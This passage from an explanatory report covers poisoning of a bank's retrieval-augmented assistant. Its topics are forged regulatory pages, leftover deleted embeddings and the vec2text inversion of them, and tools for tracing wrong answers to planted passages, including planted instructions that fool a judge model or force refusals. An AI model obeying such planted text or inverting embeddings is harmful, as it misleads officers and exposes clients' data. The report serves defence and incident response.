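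Deleting a retracted article isn't always best, because an officer who has heard about the extension elsewhere needs to learn that the agency withdrew the report. But a retraction usually repeats the false claim, and chunking can separate "the period is now 90 days" from the statement that this was an error. The pipeline should keep a short notice in a single chunk and copy the status "retraction" to every chunk of a longer notice.

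### What deletion leaves behind

By the time someone deletes a document, the system has usually made other data from it, such as chunks, embeddings, saved answers, summaries and backups. Deleting the original file leaves these in place unless a program follows the links to them and deletes them too.

Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, demonstrated the problem on a small scale with an invented refund policy, in which an unreviewed edit changed the approved 30-day refund period to 180 days. After Eric revoked the edit in the list of sources, all five test queries still retrieved the 180-day version because the searchable copy hadn't changed. Once Eric rebuilt that copy, none of the queries retrieved it. The test used one document and a simple keyword search, so the result follows from the design and can't be used to estimate how often this happens. In practice, the cause could be a failed rebuild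 job or a cache with a long lifetime. Eric advises counting a revocation as complete only when a fixed test query no longer returns the old version and the caches and replicas have caught up.

Even after a database stops returning a document, the document's embeddings may still be on the disk. Removing an embedding would break the links that approximate search follows, so the database often just marks it as deleted and hides it from results, though some systems remove it in a later clean-up. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 Wikipedia passages into each of three systems and deleted 500. ChromaDB returned nothing for the deleted passages, but its index file still contained all 500 embeddings, practically unchanged. The type of FAISS index they tested has no deletion function. The evidence for Weaviate is weaker because they couldn't read its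 file format. Because the database grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion, they inferred that the embeddings were still there.

An attacker who can read the raw files or a backup can then try to turn the embeddings back into text. With vec2text, Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 25.5% of people's names and 46.4% of places from 98 deleted biographies. Some hits could have been lucky guesses, so they also tested 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and recovered at least one name or place from nine of them. Vec2text failed on their real clinical notes, but training it on medical text helped considerably on the records they held back for testing.

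They also conclude that the attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the victim used, but their test only used other models to compare the recovered text with the original. When they applied the same recovery program to OpenAI embeddings, it recovered very little. An attacker would probably need a program trained for the bank's model, which Elaasar and Lopes showed is feasible for OpenAI's.

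For the bank, this mainly threatens confidentiality. A forged notice that the database has hidden won't reach an officer, but a client's deleted letter may still be readable in a stolen backup. EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that hiding a record from searches may not satisfy that right.

Their remedy is to encrypt the deleted embeddings and destroy the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, and recovery fell to zero, as it should with sound encryption. They rate a full rebuild of the index as no protection, because an attacker may have copied the old files first. The same objection applies to their own method, since embeddings copied before the encryption remain readable, as they acknowledge. To protect backups, the bank would have to encrypt embeddings from the day it stores them and keep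 the keys elsewhere, so that destroying a key makes every copy useless. Destroying the key also takes more than an ordinary database deletion, which can leave it on the disk.

### Tracing an answer to its passage

When an officer reports a wrong answer, somebody has to find the passage behind it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, a system that retrieves the top passages for the officer's question again. It uses a language model to judge whether each one would lead to the reported answer, true or not. It removes those that would, retrieves more, and stops when it has a full set of passages that wouldn't. Across three attacks and three question sets, it classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly.

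*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested RAGForensics on the Phantom attack, in which planted text makes the system refuse to answer. RAGForensics missed 79% of the planted passages on Natural Questions and 87% on HotpotQA, apparently because instructions in those passages misled the model that was judging them.

Their own method, RAGOrigin, doesn't ask a model for a verdict. It works down the ranking in batches and keeps going until as many batches fail to reproduce the wrong answer as succeed. It then scores each passage $u$ in those batches:

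$$RS(u) = \frac{ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)}{3}.$$

$ES$ is the similarity between the embeddings of the passage and the question. $SC$ measures how well a small language model can predict the question when given the passage, and $GC$ measures how well it can predict the wrong answer. The method puts the three scores on a common scale, averages them, splits the passages into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and flags the high-scoring group. In the main tests, it missed at most about 1% of planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine ones. Each trace took about two seconds on a server with eight GPUs and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

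RAGOrigin always splits the passages into two groups, so it will identify some as the cause even if the error came from the model's training. RAGForensics includes a check for this, which is to remove the suspect passages and ask the question again. If the system still gives the wrong answer, the passages probably weren't the cause.

Both methods assume that users report errors honestly. If someone reported the correct answer, "30 days", as an error, a tracer would flag the real rule for removal. A person should therefore compare the suspect passage with the official text before anyone deletes it. This comparison also helps distinguish a forgery from an old rule that nobody marked as superseded, since a tracer would flag both.

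Both methods also search the store as it is during the investigation. If the hijacked page has since changed and the crawler has updated the index, the passage that caused the wrong answer may be gone. RAGCharacter, the system in *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026), instead works from a log of the retrieved passages, their positions in the prompt, the exact prompt, and the answer. After a complaint, it reruns the model with one passage hidden at a time to find which omission does most to remove the wrong answer. It then repeats this with sentences and phrases until it has narrowed the cause to a few words.

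Cui and Liu measured how well the marked characters matched the planted ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Scores for five attacks, averaged over six models, ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO. When methods such as RAGForensics flagged whole passages on Natural Questions, more than 90% of the flagged characters were harmless.

This precision would help with the consultant's guide, where one false paragraph sits among accurate ones. But the method relies partly on finding the wrong answer's wording in a passage, so it would probably work poorly on a planted document that only makes answers vague. Cui and Liu also haven't tested whether removing the marked words still works after the system rebuilds its index. For a regulatory text, the bank should replace the file with a verified official copy instead of cutting out the bad words, because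 an edited version won't match any signature.

### Responding to a poisoned source

Suppose the bank discovers on 18 May that a page containing a 90-day deadline, which it has treated as the regulator's since 4 May, is a forgery. The response has five steps, and each depends on records the bank can't create afterwards.

| Step | What the bank does | What it must already have recorded |
|---|---|---|
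| Block the source | Stops fetching from it and filters its chunks out of every search | The source of every chunk |
| Find everything derived from it | Follows links to chunks, embeddings, summaries, saved answers and backups | The parents of every stored item, and where each copy is |
| Rebuild | Makes a clean index from verified originals, tests it and switches over | Original files and their hashes, approvals, and versions of the parser and embedding model |
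| Find the affected answers | Looks up every answer whose prompt contained a derived item | The exact prompt, chunk identifiers, answer, model version, user and time |
| Tell those who relied on them | Sends each person the correct deadline and what to do about it | Who saw each answer, and any filing or calendar entry that followed |

Blocking comes first because officers keep asking questions during the investigation, and a filter takes effect in seconds while a rebuild may take hours. If staff delete the page without blocking its address, the crawler may fetch it again that night. The block should cover everything from the same host until someone has checked it, since whoever planted one page could have planted others. Before the rebuild, the security team should save a copy of the poisoned index outside the search system as evidence.

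Following the links from the forged page might lead to four chunks and to an internal note that the assistant wrote from one of them. The note counts as poisoned too, along with its own chunks. If $D$ is the set of everything derived from the page and $C(a)$ is the set of items in the prompt for answer $a$, the answers to examine are

$$A = \{a : C(a) \cap D \neq \varnothing\}.$$

This set will include answers that the forgery didn't change. Staff can rerun each prompt without the forged text to help decide which answers to read first, but models vary from run to run, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the original was sound. The set can also be incomplete. If an officer typed "90 days" into a memo and a colleague uploaded it, no link connects the memo to the page, so the bank should also search the index for the false claim.

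The rebuild must start from originals checked against official copies, in case an insider replaced a signed document after intake. Restoring last week's backup would bring the forgery back. Before switching over, staff should ask the question about the deadline from several ordinary accounts, clear the saved answers and check the replicas.

A client's request for erasure may cover the logs, because the full prompts stored there contain passages from clients' letters. Storing only identifiers and hashes would reduce that problem, but RAGCharacter needs the exact prompt. The bank could encrypt the full prompts and destroy the keys after the longest period in which it might need to trace an answer.

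The last step sometimes can't wait for the others. If an officer asked on 4 May about a transaction from 20 April, the true deadline is 20 May, two days after the discovery. As soon as the bank has blocked the source, it should search the log for answers that mention the filing period and phone the people with the nearest deadlines. Correcting the assistant won't help them, because an officer who has already put 19 July in the calendar has no reason to ask again.
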